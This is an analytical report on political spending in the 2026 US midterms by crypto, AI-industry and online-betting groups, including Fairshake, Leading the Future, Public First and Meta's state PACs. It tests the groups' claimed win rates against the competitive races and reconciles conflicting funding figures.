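Brown beat Husted, leading 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN called the race with 88% of the vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). Before the vote, the political scientist David Niven had told Stevenson that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity, which had cost Republicans their usual advantage in the state. Democrats also took Republican seats in Texas and South Carolina that night.

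The result was close in a very bad year for Republicans, and Husted might have lost by more without the ads. But $64 million couldn't make up for the swing against his party. The same reasoning counts against Fairshake's story about 2024. If the national mood decided the race when Brown won, it was probably also a large part of why he lost.

### Nebraska and Illinois

Fairshake had its best result in Nebraska. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts, who sits on the Banking Committee and had voted for the CLARITY Act, faced an unexpectedly hard race against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader. Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million opposing Osborn, and Ricketts held the seat.

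*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that Osborn had spoken well of crypto, and suggests that Fairshake preferred Ricketts because of his place on the committee. That seems likely, since a sitting member who has already voted for the bill is more useful to the industry than a newcomer with friendly views. In a close Senate, a Republican seat also helps decide who sets the agenda. Fairshake called itself the biggest spender in the race, so if its money made a difference anywhere in November, it was probably here. But Nebraska is a Republican state, and Ricketts might have won without the money.

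Fairshake spent $10.3 million in Illinois to stop Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic primary for an open Senate seat. Stratton won the primary by nearly 8 points and then won the seat, even though outside money should have the most effect in a primary like this one.

Fairshake's intervention became an issue in Illinois. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that it also became an issue in other states, where some progressives successfully attacked their opponents over crypto ties. An ad that doesn't mention crypto is less effective once opponents have told voters who paid for it.

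The crypto industry's groups still had their best results in primaries. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, and $30.8 million of that (64%) backed winners. They spent nearly $8 million on Andy Barr, who won the Republican primary for Mitch McConnell's old Senate seat in Kentucky and is now headed to the Senate. They also backed the winning Democrats in safe House seats in Texas, Maryland and Georgia. Besides failing to stop Stratton, they spent $2.5 million trying to stop La Shawn Ford in another Illinois primary and $2.1 million trying to stop Oliver Gilbert in Florida, but both won their primaries and went on to win in November.

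### Testing the claim of 86 wins in 93 races

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the same races into those where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite and those where the outcome was in doubt. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

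White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so the two counts differ by one race and two wins. A few contests were still uncalled when she published on 13 November, which may explain the difference. The claim is accurate, or very nearly so.

Fairshake's win rate doesn't measure much. In the 18 competitive races, Fairshake won nine of 14 primaries and lost three of four general elections.

| Fairshake's races | Number | Won | Share won |
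|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive primaries | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Competitive general elections | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All races | 92 | 84 | 91% |
| All spending | $154.5 million | about $77 million | about 50% |

The last two rows cover the same races. The win rate by race counts every race equally, whether Fairshake spent $150,000 supporting a congressman who was certain to win or more than $50 million in Ohio. The win rate by dollar weights each race by what Fairshake spent on it. Fairshake spent about $900,000 on each of the 84 races it won and nearly $10 million on each of the eight it lost. Those eight losses cost about $77 million in total, which was half of its spending on 9% of the races.

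Most of the money spent on losing candidates went to support three Republicans: Husted, Bryan Steil in Wisconsin and Bill Huizenga in Michigan. White puts the spending on those three races at $58.6 million. That must be Fairshake's spending alone, since all the crypto groups together spent $64 million in Ohio. The groups spent just under $2 million on Steil's race, but his defeat may hurt the industry a good deal because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets.

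The rate by dollar has its own weakness, because one race can change it sharply. Fairshake must have spent around $55 million in Ohio. If Husted had gained about two more points, the share of money behind winners would have risen from about 50% to about 85%, while the rate by race would have gone from 84 to 85 out of 92. Fairshake also spends most where it expects the hardest fight, so its losses will nearly always be expensive.

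The most useful of these figures is 10 out of 18, which is about what chance would give. The sample is small, and nobody knows how those 18 races would have gone without the money.

Fairshake's claimed win rate also barely changes from one election to the next. It was 91% in 2024, when the group took credit for removing Brown, and 92% in 2026, when Brown came back. The rate is stable because most of Fairshake's candidates are never in danger of losing. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed a similar list in 2024, and 82% of those candidates had at least a 75% chance of winning before the election.

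The morning after the vote, Lang and Price gave a different figure, crediting Fairshake with 29 wins in 34 races, with several races on its list still uncalled. They seem to have counted only November contests, since Fairshake backed 32 House candidates and fought two big Senate races. Three of the six House candidates on whom it spent $1 million or more had won.

### How the industry read the result

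Fairshake said much more about Nebraska than about Ohio. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the network was proud to have helped Ricketts through a hard election cycle, and that members of the new Congress could either protect consumers and jobs "or fight progress".

The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade association, called Brown's return a major setback and expected his priorities to shape what Democrats do about digital assets, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026). Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, had said before the results that the industry's position was "night and day" better than two years earlier, but he thought Democrats would probably investigate Trump's crypto businesses if they won. Some lobbyists now wonder whether the industry backed the right candidates.

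The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Fairshake has a bloc of allies from both parties in safe House seats, most of whom will be there for years, and the GENIUS Act is law. But the CLARITY Act needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats won the chamber after crypto groups mainly helped Republicans in the general election. Fairshake can also no longer point to Brown as a warning to other senators. It can still threaten to spend, because crypto groups had used about $170 million of their $260 million by election day, leaving up to $90 million, minus running costs, for 2028.

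## Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC

Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC similar to Fairshake, launched in August 2025 and announced about $100 million in funding. The two groups share a large donor, Andreessen Horowitz, and a strategist, Josh Vlasto, who works for Fairshake and co-leads Leading the Future. According to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), the new group set out to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation, much as Fairshake tries to defeat critics of crypto.

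Its other early backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; and the AI software company Perplexity.

Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has an affiliate for each party. Think Big buys ads in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A third committee, Building the Future, promotes data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on. Leading the Future has also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where the fight over state AI rules has been especially heated, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

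### $75 million in the filings, $140 million in the announcements

Published figures for the group's fundraising vary by a factor of almost two because some count gifts and others seem to include promises.

| Date | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About $100 million | Funding announced at the launch |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | What the group said it had raised |
| 31 March 2026 | $75.1 million | Gifts in FEC filings |
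| April 2026 | More than $140 million | What the group said it and its affiliates had raised |
| August 2026 | $140 million | What an unnamed person familiar with its funding told Reuters |

Of the $75.1 million, Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million and the Brockmans gave $25 million, which leaves about $100,000 from everyone else. Lonsdale, Conway and Perplexity can't have given the parent committee more than that between them by then, whatever they had promised.

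The $140 million probably included a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never came. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all, and in February it told *The New York Times* that the second half would come by the end of March. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the money hadn't arrived by the end of June. That month, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more.

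Without that $25 million, the announced total still exceeds the March filings by about $40 million. Donors may have given some of the difference directly to the affiliates. But the announced total was about the same in August as in April, when Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported it, so either fundraising had almost stopped or the number was a sum of commitments all along. The $75.1 million is the safer figure for what donors had given the super PAC by March.

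Reporters also disagree about whose money the $50 million was. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) attributes $25 million each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders. Reuters found that each founder had personally given only about $4 million to all causes, most of it to MAGA Inc., and attributes the rest to the firm. Public Citizen also attributes the $50 million to the firm, so it includes the money in its corporate count.

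It's also hard to see where the money went. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined the network's FEC records in October. The network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules, but the FEC had no quorum and couldn't investigate.

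### OpenAI and its president's donation

OpenAI rejects frequent news descriptions of Leading the Future as its super PAC or as linked to the company. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote in June 2026. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI adds that it doesn't direct the group or have any view into its operations, and that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

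The filings support the claim about money. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.1 million, so OpenAI itself can't have given any large sum by March. But Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and some of its staff saw the Brockmans' gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

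Brockman said in May that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. In his June message to staff, ten days after OpenAI's statement, he wrote that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction it had become.

OpenAI's stated policy has also moved away from the group's. In September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state safety bills until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). By then, Brockman had signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on behalf of OpenAI, so the group was still spending his money while he and his company were publicly asking for safeguards.

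### What the group wants from Congress

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single national law on AI. Several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, but Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Supporters of a single standard argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies and help China. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws but have failed.

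Vlasto denies that the group opposes all state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and pointed out that the group supports New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

His answer is less reassuring to supporters of regulation because Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to weaken that law before she signed it. The changes weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the weakened version. It seems willing to accept a state law if the law is mild and similar to what other states require.

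The main opposing network, Public First, defends state laws but would accept their pre-emption in exchange for a comprehensive federal law. Both networks say they want some safeguards, including protections for children online. They disagree about how strict a national law must be before it replaces state laws, and what states may do in the meantime. A federal law that cancelled state rules and put little in their place would suit many of Leading the Future's donors, but Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

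### Why Alex Bores became a target

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the Democratic primary effectively decides the election. Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for many years, was retiring. Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, both members of the State Assembly, were among the Democrats who ran to replace him in June 2026.

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act and pushed for the stricter version. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, largely for that reason according to CNBC, although it supported the law that Hochul eventually signed. The group no longer needed to defeat Bores to prevent a strict New York law, but his election would have given Congress a member who knew how to write AI legislation just as it was about to work on a national law. Defeating him would also have shown other state legislators that they could be targeted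 too.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Published figures for the AI money in the race differ:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Spending for or against Bores by the two networks |
| Sataua | About $23.1 million | The same two sides, with $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him |
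| Reuters | More than $23 million | June alone, by groups backed by OpenAI and Anthropic or their executives |
| White | About $27 million | All crypto and AI super PACs |

The last figure is the $105.6 million that White gives for the three most expensive competitive races, minus the sums for Ohio and Nebraska. The higher figures may include allied groups, such as Dream NYC, which raised money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Reuters's figure for June is as large as Sataua's for the whole campaign, so either the committees spent nearly all the money in the final weeks or Reuters counted everything they reported in June.

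In other primaries, Leading the Future has preferred to talk to voters about subjects other than AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad didn't mention AI, and that the closest it came was praising Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". The group's connection to AI was harder to overlook in Manhattan, because Bores was known for his AI bill and the press covered the contest as a fight between AI companies. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets told Reuters that the contest was "basically two AI groups having it out with each other", with the candidates secondary.

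### What the New York result can and can't show

Lasher won and Bores came second. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. At best, the spending replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another, though Lasher hadn't written the RAISE Act and may be less determined to make AI his main issue.

It's not clear that the ads caused Bores to lose. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent against him, and groups outside the AI industry spent at least $13 million more on the race. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, noticed that Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is a critic of the group, which may also have kept quiet because it wanted less attention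 after months of bad press. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The race could still discourage legislators from writing strict AI laws, because they now know that sponsoring one might bring $8 million of hostile ads in a later campaign. But they have also seen another AI-funded network spend $15 million supporting the sponsor in this race. Sherrod Brown had no such network on his side when Fairshake spent against him in 2024, so the threat from Leading the Future is weaker than Fairshake's, which its donors had hoped to copy.

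### 25 wins in 26 primaries

By 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two hadn't yet faced voters. That is a 96% win rate in the decided races, or 26 out of 27 if Bores's defeat counts as a win.

Most of these candidates got fairly small sums. The group had spent just over $24 million on primaries by the end of June, including about $8 million against Bores. The other $16 million averages a little under $600,000 for each of the 28 candidates. CNBC's count doesn't separate close primaries from easy ones, so it can't show how often the money was likely to matter.

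Some of the races were clearly safe. Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that he led by 15 to 20 points. White found that none of the major crypto and AI networks backed an underdog in 2026, so Leading the Future's win rate, like Fairshake's, is a poor measure of its influence.

Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge found that most of it went to races in which the result was in doubt. But $21.3 million of that was spent for or against Bores in New York. The two networks spent the other $29.4 million on primaries outside New York, and Leading the Future's share of that is little indication of whether it can win a hard race.

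### The retreat before November

After the primaries, the group still had $31 million for the rest of the campaign, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), which suggested in July that the biggest spending might lie ahead. By 26 October, it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network had $34 million in the bank. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's final total for the general election was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

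Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and the threat to jobs, which would have made AI money embarrassing for the candidates it was meant to help. The timing fits that explanation, but a group that wants friends in both parties also has other reasons to avoid close general elections. Helping one party's candidate antagonizes the other party, and primary voters are much cheaper to reach. Leading the Future may have cut back for all these reasons.

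Leading the Future raised the most money of any AI super PAC, but groups that want stricter rules spent more than it and its network did. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker of FEC filings to put spending by Leading the Future and its network at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million by those groups. The first figure may be too low, since CNBC's $24 million through June and the $10 million for the general election add up to about $34 million, but that total is still below $44.4 million.

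### South Carolina and the other close races

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election, supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

Estimates of what the network spent on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Sataua's figure of $4.8 million includes American Mission and Building the Future. White reports nearly $4.1 million from AI groups, covering both Graham's primary runoff and the general election. If the report that the group spent its $10 million mostly in safe seats is right, some of the money must have gone to the runoff, because $4.8 million in South Carolina alone would be almost half of that total.

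The network had also supported candidates in three close House races.

| Race | Its candidate | Spending on the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $3.2 million to $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in her primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
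| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 to $310,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

The percentages are from the day after the election, when officials were still counting votes in some races. Gage says that the group lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but lists Moskowitz among its wins. Sataua treats Moskowitz's race as competitive, which makes the record one win in four. It is also doubtful whether North Carolina should count as a loss, since the group's money helped Buckhout win the primary and a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. However these races are classified, about 5% of the money in the table went to the candidate who won.

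The two AI networks don't divide strictly by party. In the Florida race, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, while Public First spent $857,000 on his Republican opponent.

All three losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so their defeats are weak evidence of whether AI money helps or hurts. The best evidence that it hurt is South Carolina, where Andrews won by 4 points after Trump had won by about 18 in 2024, a swing of about 22 points. In Ohio, where Brown beat a candidate with far more industry money behind him, the swing was about 13 points.

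Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, and in an NBC exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. So the "Data Center Darline" attack was probably useful. But local measures and a national poll can't show how many South Carolinians changed their vote because of it, and Graham could have been a weak candidate for other reasons.

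One conservative group outside Leading the Future's network, Alliance for a Better Future, did mention AI openly. It ran an ad for Senator Roger Marshall in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting him, far too little to explain the result.

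### How the group explains its record

Asked about November, Leading the Future told *Politico* that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". The group has allies from both parties in safe seats, and a long-term effort makes sense because its main goal is a federal law that Congress hasn't yet passed. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

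The group has just over $20 million left, about a fifth of the amount it announced at its launch. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied nearly all its money through March, and the Brockmans have said they have no plans to give more. Unless the group finds new donors, its 2028 campaign will depend largely on Andreessen Horowitz.

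## AI money outside the corporate count: Anthropic and Meta

Two large AI companies put money into politics through channels that Public Citizen's count doesn't cover. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Leading the Future, by contrast, must report its donors to the FEC, so anyone can look up what Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave. Meta put $65 million into super PACs that back candidates for state office.

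### Who funds Public First Action

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First Action in November 2025. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts their first fundraising goal at $50 million.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By 30 June, the group had raised $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on supporters of AI regulation. Anthropic had given nothing more by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The company gave another $20 million in July, and in August a spokesman for the group told Reuters that the total was $100 million.

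These are round figures from the group itself, but they imply that donors other than Anthropic gave about $60 million. The group won't name them. Carson told CNBC only that some of them work at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

### From the nonprofit to the ads

Public First Action, a nonprofit, passes money to three super PACs. Public First supports both parties, Jobs and Democracy buys ads in Democratic races, and Defending Our Values buys ads in Republican races. Koltai (2026) traces these transfers in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the super PACs' other donors and the candidates they spent on.

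| Step | Amount | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Donors give to Public First Action | $100 million by August | Only Anthropic's $40 million, because the company announced it |
| Public First Action gives to the super PACs | $24.3 million by 30 September | The nonprofit's name, but not its donors |
| Individuals give to the super PACs | At least $4.3 million by 30 September | Names, employers, amounts and dates |
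| Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values buy ads | $26.4 million by 1 December | Amounts, dates and candidates |

Manhattan voters could find out that Jobs and Democracy paid for advertising supporting Alex Bores in June. The committee's report for April to June lists nearly $10 million from Public First Action, according to Axios, but that nonprofit doesn't have to report who gave it the money.

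Public Citizen's count leaves out Anthropic's gifts because they went to a nonprofit rather than a super PAC. It also leaves out what the super PACs received through this route, because that money came from a nonprofit rather than a for-profit company.

The spokesman told Reuters that about half of the group's funds go toward elections. That would be $50 million, but the super PACs had received half that by the end of September and had about $1.8 million left. Either the group scaled back its plans or it counts other work as election spending. It has also supported candidates for governor, including Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).

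*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, criticised the arrangement when the nonprofit had passed on only $5.5 million. It points out that the group asks AI companies for transparency while hiding its own donors, and that Leading the Future names all of its donors. Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit with secret donors, Build American AI, but doesn't use it as its main way of influencing elections. One of Public First's named donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, said that paying for a super PAC through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard." The practice is common, but the criticism is still fair, and it now applies to more than four times as much money.

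### Dario Amodei's gift and AnthroPAC

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. Five other Anthropic employees gave it $2.15 million in June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile on White's tracker. Of these, Peter Lofgren gave just under $1 million and Jan Leike, who leads work on AI safety, gave $400,000.

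Most of these gifts arrived between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on Bores. In this case, every transfer from donor to affiliate is public.

The corporate count omits both these personal gifts and the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future. Treating one set as company money and the other as personal would be inconsistent, because in both cases senior people at an AI company were funding a group whose policies could affect their employer's value.

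AnthroPAC is a separate, conventional company PAC funded by Anthropic's employees. It can give each candidate up to the usual limit of $5,000 per election. If it gave the maximum to 100 candidates for both their primary and general elections, it would spend $1 million, a fifteenth of what Jobs and Democracy spent on Bores.

### What Anthropic and the group want

When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) listed four policies that it shared with Public First Action:

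- Developers of the most powerful AI models should have to tell the public how they manage the risks.
- Congress should pass a strong federal law on AI, and should not override state laws unless it does.
- The government should restrict exports of AI chips to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals.
- New rules should first address the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks.

By July, Anthropic was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and ultimately slow or block the release of a dangerous model (Anthropic, 2026).

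Anthropic denies that these policies are for its own benefit, saying they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Critics suspect it of promoting rules that would help its business. The policies could both increase scrutiny of Anthropic and help its business. Outside testing and fines would cost the company money and could delay its products. But it also wants the government to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the output of better ones, which would protect its products. Chip controls would also slow its Chinese competitors. White told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

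### Can a gift for education pay for campaigns?

Journalists first described Anthropic's money as campaign money. On the day of the first gift, Bloomberg Government published *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and Reuters reported much the same. Anthropic's announcement that day mentioned public education but no ban on using the money for campaigns. In July, the company wrote that both gifts were only for education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to help or hurt anyone running for office at any level of government.

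The Campaign Legal Center nevertheless includes AI companies' gifts to nonprofits in its total of more than $180 million, which it calls "an open effort to elect candidates". The usual argument against restrictions like Anthropic's is that money given for education frees other money for campaigns.

The group's own figures show how this could work. Suppose it wants to spend $50 million on education and $50 million on elections. Anthropic's $40 million pays for most of the education, so the other donors' $60 million can cover the remaining $10 million and all of the election spending. If Anthropic had given nothing and the education budget had stayed the same, only $10 million would have been left for elections. Tax rules make the effect stronger, because campaigning can't be the main activity of this kind of nonprofit, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on campaigns.

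The argument depends on the assumption that the group would have done the same education work without Anthropic. It might have done less, in which case the gifts added little to its campaigns. The group also sent its super PACs $24.3 million, much less than in the example. Its other donors could have covered that and still had about $36 million left for education. So Anthropic's gifts probably freed some money for campaigns, but much less than $40 million.

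It's also hard to separate education from campaigning. In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who favour AI rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. All but Hawley were running for office in 2026. An ad that praises a senator's record on AI but doesn't ask for votes can count as education, though it may help the senator just as much as a campaign ad.

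The super PACs' ads did little to educate viewers about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the affiliates of both Public First and Leading the Future ran ads for or against Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, neither Jobs and Democracy's ad for Colin Allred nor Defending Our Values' ad for Carlos De La Cruz mentioned AI.

### How Public First's candidates did

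By 9 July, Public First's side had won 10 of its 11 primaries, according to CNBC. The exception was Bores, who accounted for 57% of the super PACs' spending during the cycle, so at most 43% of the network's money backed winners. Fairshake's success rate is also lower when measured by dollars than by races, because of one very expensive defeat.

The table covers $23 million of the $26.4 million that the network's super PACs spent.

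| Race | Public First's side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th district | For Alex Bores (D) | $15.0 million | Lost the primary |
| North Carolina, 4th district | For Valerie Foushee (D) | $1.6 million | Won the primary |
| Florida, 25th district | For Scott Singer (R) and against a Republican rival | $1.6 million | Singer was nominated, but lost in November |
| Texas, 35th district | For Carlos De La Cruz (R) | $1.5 million | Won the runoff, 58% to 42% |
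| Texas, 9th district | For Alex Mealer (R) and against her rival | $1.0 million | Won the runoff, 69% to 31% |
| Alabama, 2nd district | For Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | $960,000 | Won the primary, but lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost in November |
| Texas, 33rd district | For Colin Allred (D) | $400,000 | Won the runoff, 55% to 45% |
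| Nebraska, Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | $263,000 | Won the primary and in November |

The runoff results come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker.

Foushee's race is the one the money is most likely to have decided. Foushee, a sitting congresswoman, led by only about 1,000 votes on the night of the March primary, after Public First had spent $1.6 million supporting her (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). She may have won without the ads, but even a small effect would have been enough to change the result. Mealer won her runoff by 38 points, so she probably didn't need the help.

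Four of the November races in the table were competitive, counting Florida, which was also counted as competitive for Leading the Future. Public First's side won two of them, Colorado and Nebraska. Public First spent $3.4 million on the four contests, including their primaries, but only a quarter of that was on the winning side. By the same test, Leading the Future won one of four competitive races. A difference of one race doesn't show that voters preferred the candidates who wanted stricter AI rules.

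The Colorado result is also weak evidence that the ads worked. Evans was a Republican incumbent in a very good year for Democrats, and another super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 to help his opponent, Manny Rutinel, in the primary. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds that group, but it works mainly on AI regulation, according to White. The national swing toward Democrats also helps explain why Marques and Singer lost.

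Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. But in close races, most Republicans with either network's backing lost. Carson told CNBC in July that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, but its super PACs were active in only 14.

### Meta's state super PACs

Meta's $65 million is nearly as much as the $79 million that all AI super PACs had spent on federal races by election day, according to White. Meta's money went to four committees. The company set up Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California for its home state and the American Technology Excellence Project for other states. Forge the Future supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* lists a $1.37 million gift from Meta to Forge the Future in February 2026.

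Meta also joined Google in creating California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature.

Public Citizen misses this money because it uses FEC data, and committees that work only on state elections report to state agencies. Meta's name is in the state records, while the donors to Public First Action are hidden. But each state has its own forms and deadlines, and the reports would have to be collected one state at a time.

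Including Meta's $65 million would roughly double Public Citizen's figure for AI and Big Tech. It would be fair to include it in a count of gifts, but Meta's committees may not have spent all the money. In August, Jenkins described the $65 million as what they were "prepared to spend". By then, a little over $20 million from AI companies had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Most of it went to races in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas.

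Meta chose to spend at the state level because states have written most of the country's AI laws. When it set up the committees in 2025, it said it would back candidates of either party who welcomed AI development and wanted parents to decide how their children use apps and AI. Meta builds AI models and runs social networks that millions of teenagers use, so state laws on AI or social media can raise its costs. Leaving those decisions to parents could also mean fewer duties for the company. Meta's financial interest in state law is as direct as Anthropic's in federal law, although Anthropic is asking for more regulation and Meta mostly for less. Meta declined to discuss its spending with Reuters and didn't answer Jenkins.

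Nobody seems to have published a full count of how Meta's candidates did in November. White's tracker covers only federal races, and so do the Cook ratings she uses to separate close contests from safe ones. To test Meta's record the same way as Fairshake's, someone would have to take the candidates' names from each state's filings and work out which races were competitive. A simple win rate would probably look impressive, because most state legislative seats are safe for one party.

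## Online betting companies and Win for America

Online betting companies spent their election money on state politics, while crypto and AI companies mostly tried to influence Congress. DraftKings, FanDuel and a few rivals put at least $136 million into state elections during the 2026 cycle. More than half of that money went first to Win for America, the federal super PAC that Public Citizen includes in its count.

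### Why betting companies care about statehouses

In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that restricted states' power to authorise sports betting, and states have made their own rules since. Sports betting is now legal in 39 states, more than 30 of which allow it online (Adkins and Scribner, 2026, *Why sportsbooks are pouring $80 million into the midterms*). States that report their revenue from it collected $138 million in 2019 and $3.74 billion in 2025.

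State legislatures decide whether sportsbooks, the companies that take bets, may operate. Where betting is already legal, they also decide how much to tax sportsbooks' revenue and which bets to allow. Illinois recently raised its taxes, some politicians in Ohio want to make mobile betting illegal again, and New Jersey has considered banning certain "micro" bets, which are typically on a single play. Axios' *DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics, Bet365 fund sports gambling super PAC*, the first report on Win for America's donors, found that the group had no plans to spend on federal campaigns.

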